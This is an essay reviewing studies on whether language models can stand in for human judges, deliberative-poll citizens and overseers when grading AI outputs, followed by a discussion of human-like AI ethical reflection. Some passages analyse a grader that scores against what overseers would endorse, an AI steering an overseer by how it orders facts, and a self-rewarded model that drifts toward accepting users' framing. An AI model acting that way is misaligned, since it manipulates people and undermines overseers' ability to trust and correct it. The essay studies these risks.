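Since the judges' opinions don't reveal what moved them, a developer might look for a prompt that draws on what a model has already learned about how judges behave. Posner and Saran tried several such prompts. They first asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction in each of four versions of the case. It predicted 18 for three versions and 17 for the fourth, so it missed the one version in which most judges reversed. On average, its predicted share of convictions upheld differed from the judges' actual share by 0.23, compared with 0.21 when GPT-4o decided the case itself.

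They then told GPT-4o that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. It now mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work in its explanations, but dismissed it as no excuse for his earlier actions. The defendant still made no significant difference to its decisions. The model's distance from the judges fell to 0.18, but only because it had stopped responding to the precedent.

Asking GPT-4o to adopt a different judicial philosophy did not help either. Legal scholars call judges formalists if they decide by applying legal rules, and realists if they also respond to morality, policy or the people involved. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a 1949 article by Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about a murder case, and asked how each would rule on the sympathetic defendant when the precedent favored upholding his conviction. It predicted two votes to uphold, two to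 reverse and one abstention. But when they told it to decide the case as a realist itself, it upheld the conviction every time and defended the result with policy arguments.

The defendant's character had a significant effect on GPT-4o under only one prompt, which had it assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran count this as a step toward the judges' behavior, but by their own description the effect was in the opposite direction, since GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic.

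Newer models were mostly further from the judges. Posner and Saran ran the experiment 14 more times, varying the model and the amount of randomness in its output. In 12 runs the results were closer to the students'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1, whose distance from the judges was 0.07 in one run and 0.25 in the other, so its close match may have been luck. The models they class as reasoning models were between 0.25 and 0.60 away, and the others between 0.07 and 0.25. Gemini 3 Pro was the furthest, at 0.58 and 0.60. A model that followed the precedent in every case would be 0.58 away.

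This comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models came from different companies and some worked from summaries while others read the full documents. Still, the models that reason before answering were no better than the others at matching experienced human judges, and were often worse. Several of the models that read the full documents responded to the defendant's character, but not always in the same direction as the judges.

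### Consistency and the choice of target

Many readers told Posner and Saran that GPT-4o had simply judged better than the judges, because it followed the law and ignored a factor that judges swear to ignore. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that contradicted their decision to reverse, apparently by mistake, while none of GPT-4o's 100 explanations contradicted its decision. In the car accident case, judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

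An earlier statistical model also did better than judges at following a legal rule. New York law required judges to set bail solely on the risk that a defendant would flee. According to Posner and Saran, a 2018 study found that the model predicted this risk much better than judges did, and that using it could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges did worse partly because many also considered the seriousness of the crime, which the law did not allow.

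Posner and Saran reject the idea that GPT-4o was the better judge, mainly because it decided like a law student and hardly anyone thinks students are better judges than professionals. This argument is weak because experience could make someone a better judge in most respects but also more willing to bend the rules for a defendant who seems to deserve it. Students might then be better at following the rules.

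A better reason for doubt is that a judge can be consistent and wrong. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable opportunity if they can fully compensate the other side. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Each was highly consistent, but they gave opposite advice. In the war crimes appeal, a model that always followed the precedent would uphold or reverse the same man's conviction depending on which of two conflicting decisions the experimenters had given it. This method is consistent, but it doesn't settle which decision stated the law correctly.

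Even if GPT-4o did apply the law better, calling it the better judge changes the target from matching the judges' verdicts to applying the law correctly. The bail model could beat judges because researchers could measure an outcome, whether defendants fled. A developer with a standard like that can score outputs against it directly and doesn't need to simulate anyone. But if the grader is supposed to give the verdict these judges would give, upholding a conviction they would reverse is an error, however good the legal argument for it. A developer may reasonably choose either target, but can't present a grader's consistency with the law as evidence that it reproduces the judges' views.

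The two targets sometimes overlap. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, and *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) cites legal scholars who think this standard partly describes how people behave and partly prescribes how they should. On that view, ordinary people's judgments help determine the correct answer, so a standard independent of those judgments can't justify a model's departure from them.

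The judges might also have reached different verdicts after more deliberation. They had less than an hour, worked alone and never learned that the defendant's character might have influenced them. If they saw both versions of the case and the overall results, some might decide that the defendant's character should not have influenced them, and their oath gives reason to expect this. GPT-4o's verdict would then have been closer to their considered judgment than their own first decision was. Others might defend their decisions on the realist view that a judge should sometimes depart from a rule to avoid a bad outcome. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because each judge decided only once.

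If judges did stand by their sympathy, a faithful simulation would reproduce it. Posner and Saran point out that an AI that fully matched human judges would decide as a realist and explain itself as a formalist, so its opinions would not reveal how it had decided. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge.

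## Simulated citizens compared with a real deliberative poll

The judges in the war crimes appeal each decided once, so nobody knows what they would have concluded after more thought. On political questions, deliberative polls are one of the few sources of opinion measured both before and after deliberation. A representative sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts from opposing sides, and then answers the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, *DeliberationBench*, 2026). Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls. The second survey is a reasonable approximation of a group's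 slow judgment, but not a neutral one, since somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing material.

### South Korea's poll on two reactors

South Korean president Moon Jae-in had promised to phase out nuclear power, and in 2017 he suspended work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, that were 28.8% complete. After an outcry, he held a deliberative poll on whether to finish them, and he later followed its recommendation. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the organizers surveyed 20,000 people and drew a panel of 500 from the 5,981 who were interested in taking part. Panel members received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures, and 471 of them completed a three-day forum. In each of its four sessions, they heard presentations from both sides, talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and put questions to the advocates. Many still complained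 that they had too little time for discussion.

Among panel members who had chosen a side, 57.0% favored resuming construction in the first survey, 59.3% after studying the materials, and 59.2% after the forum. Opinion changed much more than these percentages did, because the undecided share of the panel fell from 35.8% at first to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%.

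Most of the panel (53.2%) also wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, which members couldn't express by choosing between resuming and halting construction. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, infers that they cared most about safety but thought South Korea could not switch to renewable energy right away, so finishing the two reactors was the practical choice.

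### 498 simulated citizens

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce this poll. They built 498 agents from records of the first survey, which they chose to match the real panel in initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent was a language model with a short profile giving one respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors.

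The agents first chose between resuming and halting. They then read a summary of each side's case, about 340 Korean characters long, and chose again. Finally, they debated in groups of six for three rounds, each speaking once per round, and answered the survey privately after every round. The researchers ran the procedure on six models. The table gives the percentage in favor of resuming among those who chose a side.

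| | First survey | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The models' initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 89%, and all six ended with a majority for halting it, the opposite of the panel's recommendation. In five of the six, the summaries lowered support for resuming, although the panel's own materials had slightly raised it. Repeating the first survey's 57.0% as a forecast would have missed the final figure by 2.2 points, while the models missed it by 10 to 29. Because real support changed so little, the poll mainly tests whether a simulation produces shifts in opinion that didn't happen.

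Where two groups of real respondents, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. But the agents' level of support within each group differed from the real level by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model. When the researchers added an option to reserve judgment, the share of undecided agents fell during the procedure in every model, as it had in the panel, but the starting share ranged from 11% to 67% across models and the final share from 0% to 27%.

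### What moved the agents

To test whether discussion caused the changes, Jang and colleagues repeated the procedure as a "sealed monologue", in which each agent spoke three times but saw only its own earlier turns. The final shares were within 9 points of those from the debates. In four of the six models, the monologues ended closer to the real panel than the debates did.

The same thing happened in a larger set of debates on environmental and family policy. Depending on the model, 41% to 50% of agents changed sides in the debates, and 39% to 44% in the monologues. Asking the survey question again without any discussion changed 5% to 30% of answers. On six of the seven questions tested, groups ended with similar positions whether they started unanimous on one side, unanimous on the other, or evenly split. Those final positions depended more on the model than on the group members' original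 views.

This movement nearly stopped when the researchers added one line to each agent's first speaking prompt stating the position it had started with. In the policy debates, the share of agents changing sides fell from 40–49% to 0–15%. The agents' own earlier statements seem to have kept them from changing sides, since many more did so when the researchers removed those statements from the transcript before surveying them.

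For the reactor poll, the researchers used this line to tell agents what their real respondents had answered in the first survey. Respondents who had been undecided got no such line. The final shares moved closer to the panel's, to between 43% and 54%, but this was mostly because agents took whatever side they were told. A simple calculation shows how little else is needed. Suppose that the 64.2% of agents with a stated side keep it, and that the rest end up like the agents in the ordinary debate. For GPT-6-sol, the predicted share is then

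0.642 × 57.0 + 0.358 × 44.2 = 52.4

and the experiment gave 51.4. The same calculation comes within about 2 points for four of the other models and within 5 for DeepSeek. So the improvement comes from copying people's first answers.

Another control varied only the stated source of an argument. Each agent read a statement against its current position, which was attributed to the agent itself, an expert or another participant, or left unlabeled. The table shows how many agents then switched sides.

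| Model | Another participant | Expert | No source | Agent's own last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 18.1% | 33.5% | 74.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6-luna | 57.0% | 76.3% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 19.5% | 41.6% | 43.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 9.8% | 21.5% | 37.3% | 82.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18.7% | 14.7% | 36.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 11.2% | 16.3% | 42.4% | 84.9% |

The experts did worse here than no source at all, so the agents were not simply trusting strangers less than experts, as people may also do. A person who weighed the argument on its merits would not respond so differently to the same words. Jang and colleagues can't tell whether the agents were trying to be consistent, had persuaded themselves, or read a statement of their position as an instruction. The result is also a reason for caution about reasoning graders. A reasoning trace consists entirely of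 the model's own earlier text, so an early sentence could influence the grader more than its content deserves.

The last control tested whether the models were relying on memory of the real poll. The poll was famous, and all six models recalled, when asked directly, that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers therefore replaced Shin-Kori with a fictional plant called Garam and removed the date and local place names. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final share fell from 45.0% to 18.7%. If memory of the real case affected the original simulation, it probably made the match look better than it was.

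Reading the transcripts would not have revealed any of this. Two model judges rated the policy debates for justification, respect and other qualities of good discussion. Groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as high as ordinary groups on every measure except appeals to the common good. On respect, they scored 1.95 out of 2, compared with 1.25 for ordinary groups.

### Limits of the test, and other tests

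Jang and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off, which is the study's biggest limitation as evidence about long deliberation. Their agents wrote a few sentences per turn and answered the survey without a written chain of thought. The simulated discussion was also much more limited than the real one, which had moderators, expert presentations and three days of meetings. The organizers never released individual answers from the later surveys, so the researchers could compare only group totals, and even a perfect match would not have shown that the right agents had changed their minds.

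*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, six of which reasoned before answering. The models acted as "digital twins" of 341 people, based on their demographics and personality scores. Each person had rated a statement about immigration or oil and fuel on a five-point scale, seen other people's ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. Ratings from the models without reasoning would have to move an average of 0.50 points to match the distribution of people's ratings, and those from the reasoning models 0.85 points. Two random halves of the human sample were 0.06 points apart on this measure. On another measure, the reasoning models came slightly closer to people than the other models did. The twins also changed their ratings more than people did, and in 11 of the 12 models, their revisions followed the ratings they were shown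 more closely than people's revisions did.

This result and Jang and colleagues' finding that agents discount their peers could both be true, because the studies made different comparisons. Proma and colleagues showed the twins a set of ratings and compared their responses with people's, while Jang and colleagues presented arguments and compared the effects of different source labels. An agent could follow a crowd's ratings too readily and still give a single participant's argument less weight than the same argument without a name.

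Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, used a second real poll, America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 American voters met to discuss national policy. Some questions asked participants how ignorant or unreasonable they thought the other party's supporters were. Deliberation lowered the voters' hostility by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. The drop was five to seven times as large for personas on Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3. Personas on DeepSeek V3 hardly changed, and those on GPT-5.1 became more hostile by 0.50. The personas had only read briefings, while the real voters had also met each other, which may explain some of the difference.

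Wali and Tayyab then replaced the policy briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, from which Wali and Tayyab conclude that something in the policy material triggers GPT-5.1's hostility. The more basic problem is that these articles moved the personas more than three times as far as the whole event moved people, even though they contain no reason to think better of one's political opponents. Prompting Gemini to reason step by step eliminated shifts in the wrong direction on individual questions, but its average shift was still 5.7 times the human one.

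A group can also agree more after a discussion without having deliberated well. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, therefore used a measure from political science, the Deliberative Reason Index, which tracks whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation for the considerations and another for the policies, and

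index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6 and their policy rankings at 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the index is 0.8. If their policy rankings correlate at −0.2 instead, the gap is 0.8 and the index is −0.6. Two people who disagree about everything can still score 1 if they disagree about the policies as much as they do about the considerations.

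In 12 real citizens' assemblies, deliberation raised the index by about 0.10. Groups of five models, including some with reasoning turned on, discussed the same topics and raised it by about 0.03 when given detailed instructions on how to deliberate. Their discussions scored almost the same as human ones for courtesy and justification. But the models' views were only about a third as diverse as people's at the start, and they moved slightly further apart during deliberation, while people's moved closer together.

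Flechtner also ran a small pilot with personas based on real clusters of opinion. This made the groups more diverse than the real assemblies, but the index did not improve. The agents' agreement about the considerations increased, but their policy rankings did not become more similar. In the real assemblies, agreement on policies had risen more than agreement on considerations.

### Simulating named people from interviews

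Jang and colleagues' profiles held only five facts about each person, so richer ones might work better. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had already tried this for ordinary surveys. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. A model then received the full transcript and answered questions as that person. On 177 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, the model gave the person's own answer 68.85% of the time. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers, so the model was

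68.85 / 81.25 = 85%

as accurate as the people themselves. Models that had only demographic facts reached 71%.

This was an impressive result for survey answers, but it is weak evidence about considered views. The participants received no balanced briefing between the two surveys, and nobody asked them to discuss or reconsider anything, so the 85% measures how well the model reproduced the quick answers that deliberation is supposed to improve. Some of the answers were also in the interviews. A later analysis by Park and colleagues found that the transcripts stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

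In the same study, Park and colleagues ran a rough test of how simulated people react to something new, putting both the participants and their simulations through five psychology experiments. The simulations showed the same four significant effects as the people, but exaggerated all of them. In one case, the effect was 0.33 standard deviations for people and 2.97 for the simulations. When the researchers repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it each person's survey answers as well as the interview, the typical effect was still 4.9 times too large. This is partly because simulated people differ too little from each other, which makes any effect look large relative to the spread. Still, the pattern resembles the exaggerated shifts in America in One Room.

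Later tests of individual simulations gave weaker results. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins built from extensive personal data had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins built from demographics alone and 0.629 for random answers. The answers from the twins with extensive data correlated with the real person's at only about 0.20. Park and colleagues' newer simulations captured differences between people better. They matched the real person's answers on 73% of survey questions, compared with 64% for a simulation given no personal information.

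Predicting how a particular person will respond to an argument is harder still. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that six models failed entirely to predict people's views after a social media debate without being given those people's initial beliefs. Even with those beliefs, the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether a reply to an online post would change the poster's view, and all eight agreed only slightly with the human labels.

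### Helping people deliberate

Models do much better when real people deliberate. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls and covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and chatbot design. Participants rated the proposals, chatted for about ten minutes, and rated them again. A quarter were in a control group that talked about travel instead.

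The researchers compared the average change in support for each proposal with the change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats, both on national policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such association, so discussing the topic was evidently responsible. The p-values are evidence of an association but don't measure its strength. The comparison also uses averages, so it can't show whether the chats and the polls changed the minds of similar people.

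In the polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but in the chats it did not narrow. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that users may hear what they want to hear more often from a model than from a fellow citizen with opposing views. A chat also leaves out the experience of meeting such a person.

This success is compatible with the failures of simulated citizens because a model has less to supply in a chat. The person brings the initial opinion, the experience behind it and a sense of what matters, and the model only has to contribute useful facts and arguments. A model simulating a citizen has to supply all of these and get them right.

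Suppose two teachers both prefer the fluent essay at first, and then each reads a model's note that the essay's statistic concerns a different kind of street. One changes her mind, while the other still forgives the error because the essay is so well written. The same note helped both teachers reach a considered verdict, and the model needed no information about either of them to write it. To simulate them, it would have had to predict which one would change her mind.

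Developers could therefore use models to improve the human labels instead of replacing them, by having an overseer discuss each output with a model before judging it. At ten minutes each, the 3,000 judgments in one of Ye and Benton's starting batches would take 500 hours. The model's opinions could also bias the labels. In the debate experiment, a single AI advocate talked people out of right answers about as often as wrong ones. Comparing several models might not reveal this influence, because all six of Hewitt and colleagues' models affected people in much the same way.

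The polls offer an outside check on this influence, but Hewitt and colleagues do not propose training models to match them. A model could shift opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll by different means. It might also sometimes have good reason to shift opinion the other way, for example because it has better information than the poll's participants.

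## Ethical questions and the human way of reflecting

Hewitt and colleagues could compare their chats with real polls. Many ethical questions have no such record because they are new and nobody has deliberated about them. A grader still has to score outputs that raise these questions, and even a careful written specification leaves some of them open. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), argued that advanced AIs will have to settle such cases by reflection, and that people have reason to want them to reflect in a recognizably human way. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

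### From familiar cases to unfamiliar ones

People learn what "honest" or "cruel" means from ordinary examples and then have to apply the words to cases unlike any of them. Carlsmith compares this to out-of-distribution generalization, the machine-learning problem of handling inputs that differ from the training data. Philosophers do this deliberately. One might define knowledge as justified true belief, then test the definition on someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The belief is true and the person has good grounds for it, yet most people wouldn't call it knowledge. The philosopher then has to revise the definition or reject that reaction.

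Philosophers revise their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. They give weight to judgments about cases but can discard them, and they can also favor a principle because it is simple or plausible in itself. Suppose a researcher believes that pain is what makes an experiment wrong, that painful experiments on human infants are never acceptable, and that painful experiments on pigs are acceptable if they lead to a medicine. If pigs feel pain much as infants do, the three beliefs conflict. She could decide that painful experiments on pigs are unacceptable too, or she could keep her view of pigs and decide that something besides pain matters, such as the life an infant has ahead of it. Either change would make her beliefs consistent, and the method doesn't determine which she should make.

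Carlsmith gives the ethics of medical experiments on pigs as an example of a question that may have no single correct answer. People may still care how an AI answers it, because they have their own way of extending their values, even if they can't describe it and it depends on accidents of human psychology. If so, teaching an AI to reflect on ethics is more like raising it in a particular culture than teaching it mathematics, where any intelligent being might reach the same results.

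An AI would then need to be both able and disposed to reflect in ways people would endorse. Carlsmith expects the ability to come with general intelligence, since a system much smarter than people could work out how they would extend a concept. He worries more that it could know this and still reason differently. A grader might correctly predict that the overseer would give up experiments on pigs, and then score outputs by a different principle. Rewarding the grader for matching labels corrects this directly only on labeled cases.

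Ethics also provides little feedback to train on. Researchers can test a forecasting method on questions whose answers will be known next month, but the question about the pigs won't be settled that way. They could observe what people come to agree on, though Carlsmith points out that whether the consensus is right is a separate question.

### The example of manipulation

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a concept on which a mistake could do permanent damage. Brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but people have no settled view of emotional rhetoric and much else. An AI that can predict how a listener will respond to each possible wording has far more influence than any parent, teacher or advertiser, so it would constantly face cases that people have never had to decide. Often it couldn't ask people what they think, because the interaction might be too complex to explain, there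 might be no time, or the way it explained the choice might determine their answer.

This last difficulty arises when an overseer talks with a model before judging. Suppose the model can predict that the teacher will choose the fluent essay with probability 0.20 if the model first tells her about the false statistic, and 0.55 if it first reads her the essay's best paragraph. She hears every relevant fact in both conversations. The model could ask which order she prefers, but it can also predict how the wording of that question will affect her answer.

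The overseer's judgment after long deliberation may not be a single fact that a good enough model could discover. It depends on who leads the discussion and how, and some ways of leading it would disqualify the result. A developer who uses this judgment as a training target has already assumed some view of what counts as manipulation.

### How exact the match must be

Carlsmith doesn't think an AI has to reflect exactly as a person would. In his earlier essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argued that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behavior on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He now applies the same standard to reflection. An AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and a slightly inhuman way of refining it might still behave honestly wherever it matters. It doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognize that people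 don't want it to kill them or escape their control. Many borderline cases also matter less because they are borderline, so someone who values life doesn't have to settle whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive.

A concept also has to hold up only under as much optimization as an AI will apply to it. An AI that merely avoids dishonesty will probably meet fewer strange cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. This is less reassuring about graders, because by Carlsmith's standard their concepts have to hold up through a full training run.

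He also accepts that the cases where reflection matters most tend to need the closest match. He would postpone many of them, build safe AIs for less delicate work first, and then use those AIs to study the harder questions. But the question of manipulation can't be postponed, because those AIs could already manipulate the researchers they were helping.

Different people may also reflect differently. Carlsmith treats the question of whose reflection an AI should follow like the question of whose values it should serve, and assumes only that the answer is some person or group. For a grader, choosing an overseer formally settles whose reflection to follow. But if the overseer is a group, its members may disagree about what counts as a good reason to change one's mind, and a vote on the verdict won't resolve that disagreement.

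### What good philosophy is

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, commented that the essay understates the difficulties. Getting examples and evaluations from people is slow and expensive, and the evaluations may become unreliable when a superhuman system optimizes against them. Dai also wrote that methods for using AI to help people supervise stronger AI have been underwhelming so far and seem to face special problems in philosophy, and that an AI could look philosophically competent while lacking something important.

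Dai's last objection is that philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, so an AI that copied human philosophy would copy errors too. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone else or somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and Dai finds neither acceptable. Dai attributes much of this to our lack of a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be. A teacher can recognize good philosophy without defining it and can change her mind by the next essay, but a developer has to put a standard into a grader before each stretch of training, and the policy may exploit whatever the standard leaves out.

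Elsewhere, Dai describes philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies that grows exponentially. If each argument has three replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 replies. Nobody can read them all, and philosophers who have read the same part of the tree often reach different conclusions. A reasoning trace covers only a few branches, so a grader simulating an overseer would have to follow the ones she would think worth pursuing.

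Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, suspects it would be a mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, though he notes that Carlsmith's essay says only that philosophers typically work this way. He defends an alternative, foundationalism, in which one looks for principles that need no further justification once fully understood. Reactions to cases can help someone find such principles but don't justify them. On this approach, the researcher would ask whether her principle about pain is plausible in itself, and her comfort with existing experiments on pigs would not count against it.

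The lecture slides *Reflective Equilibrium* also argue that people who start from their immediate reactions to unfamiliar cases have no justification for trusting those reactions, while people who start only from familiar cases have no justification for generalizing to unfamiliar ones. This is a problem for Carlsmith because he wants AIs to reflect so that they can handle unfamiliar cases. He could answer that he wants AIs to extend concepts in ways people would endorse, whether or not anyone can prove that the results are correct. But people also disagree about the method, so a developer who trains a grader to seek reflective equilibrium is taking a side in that disagreement.

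Another commenter thought that a world in which AIs face the manipulation problem would already be absurdly dangerous, and asked whether Carlsmith thinks a pause in AI development would be ideal but impossible.

### A more hopeful view

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for the research organization Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they know things they can't check, such as that stars continue to exist after leaving the observable universe. Developers who aim for philosophical competence should be able to do at least as well as evolution did.

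Bentham's Bulldog adds that if moral truth depends on what people would value under ideal conditions, an AI should find it easier to discover, because what people would value can be verified. The evidence on simulated deliberation makes this doubtful. A deliberative poll is expensive and tests only one set of conditions, and the teacher's two conversations show why another set might give a different result.

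The post describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman as perhaps the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would see which did best on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, then trust those AIs on questions nobody can check.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning on checkable problems may not carry over to ethics, since a moral conclusion may depend on starting with the right intuitions. But training for superintelligence might also improve those intuitions by removing common biases, such as our failure to grasp the scale of large problems. Combining the views of several successful AIs could reduce the remaining errors. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if even this failed, it is hard to see what could assure us that an AI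 had the right answers.

There is a little evidence on whether reasoning learned from checkable problems carries over. In Ni and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which were trained this way, mostly did worse than ordinary models at predicting how people would split over contested labels. The tests measured how well models predict people rather than how well they find moral truths, and the models were far from superintelligent, so the results hardly refute Shulman.

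A reader of Forethought's post objected that people don't have to rely on extrapolation alone, because they can reason about any relevant differences between ethics and checkable fields and adjust for them. Someone suggested in reply that people could also test the AIs on philosophical cases where they are confident of the answer. The first reader thought this was better but incomplete, because people should also ask whether the norms behind an AI's reasoning are plausible in themselves. That leads back to Dai's problem, since people would need some account of good philosophy to judge the norms.

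Bentham's Bulldog also proposes that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and that the resulting AIs grade the next generation. This works only if a judge can recognize better philosophy than it can produce, and another reader of Forethought's post doubted that it can. An October 2026 experiment tested a small version of the idea by having a model grade its own moral arguments.

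### Training a model to argue well

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind asked whether a model that learns to argue well about moral questions also learns to judge them well. They trained a Gemma 4 model with 8 billion parameters and used no human labels in the reward.

The dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger Gemma model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties and translated them into logical formulas. A solver then checked whether a character could fulfill either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. This excluded dilemmas with easy compromises, but the formulas could not express that one duty outweighs the other. The researchers paired each remaining dilemma with five ethical frameworks, such as Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, producing 780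 prompts.

For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from the assigned framework. It then compared every pair in both orders, making 56 judgments. Before giving an overall preference, it considered 15 aspects of quality, such as whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the tone suits the subject. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. A statistical model turned the results into a strength s for each argument, using

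P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + ν e^(s_j))

where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. With ν = 2, two equally strong arguments would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. After a penalty for length, an argument's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. Training acted directly only on the visible answers, leaving out the reasoning before them. Over 48 steps with 32 prompts each, the model judged its own work about 86,000 times.

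Before training, the judge's preferences matched human ratings of argument quality fairly well. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it preferred the same argument regardless of presentation order about two-thirds of the time. In those pairs, it chose the argument that people had rated higher 78.5% of the time, rising to 93.3% where the human ratings differed most. This shows that the judge could roughly predict which arguments people consider good, but not whether it could predict which moral conclusions they would accept.

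De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then used three outside tests. In MoralChoice, the model chooses between two actions, and they checked whether its verdict changed when they swapped the order of the options. ELEPHANT contains requests for personal advice and measures whether a model takes the narrator's side or accepts the user's framing of the problem. In MORABLES, the model picks the moral of a fable from five options.

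| What the test measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but it sided with narrators about as often as before. It also accepted users' framing more often and did slightly worse at understanding fables. Each version of the model judged whether its own replies accepted the user's framing. A larger Gemma judge also found an increase, of 4.3 points, but it flagged far more replies overall, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

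The model also used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, and the reward favored "must" and "should" over every other stylistic feature the researchers measured. Its answers to the training prompts grew from 780 to 1,078 words, while the reasoning before them shrank from 392 to 265. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, which is the one the user supplied, but they have not tested this explanation.

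In one further run, they replaced the novels with machine-written dilemmas, and in another, they trained the reasoning along with the answers. Both runs reduced order effects about as much as the original run, but their models sided with the narrator more often than the original model, by 4.6 and 3.7 points respectively. The model with trained reasoning deliberated longer on the advice posts, writing traces of 462 words compared with 343, but it accepted the user's framing 5.8 points more often.

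The study trained one small model once in each setup, and no person evaluated the trained model's arguments. It also can't show whether a separate, fixed judge would have had the same effect.

### Consistent verdicts that people would reject

A moral verdict is suspect if it changes when two options are swapped, because their order shouldn't matter, but a verdict that stays the same can still be wrong. For example, two flatmates might separately ask a model about the same quarrel and get answers that only the other should apologize. If swapping the options in either conversation doesn't change the answer, the model gets a perfect score for consistency, even though the two verdicts contradict each other and nobody who had heard both sides could endorse both.

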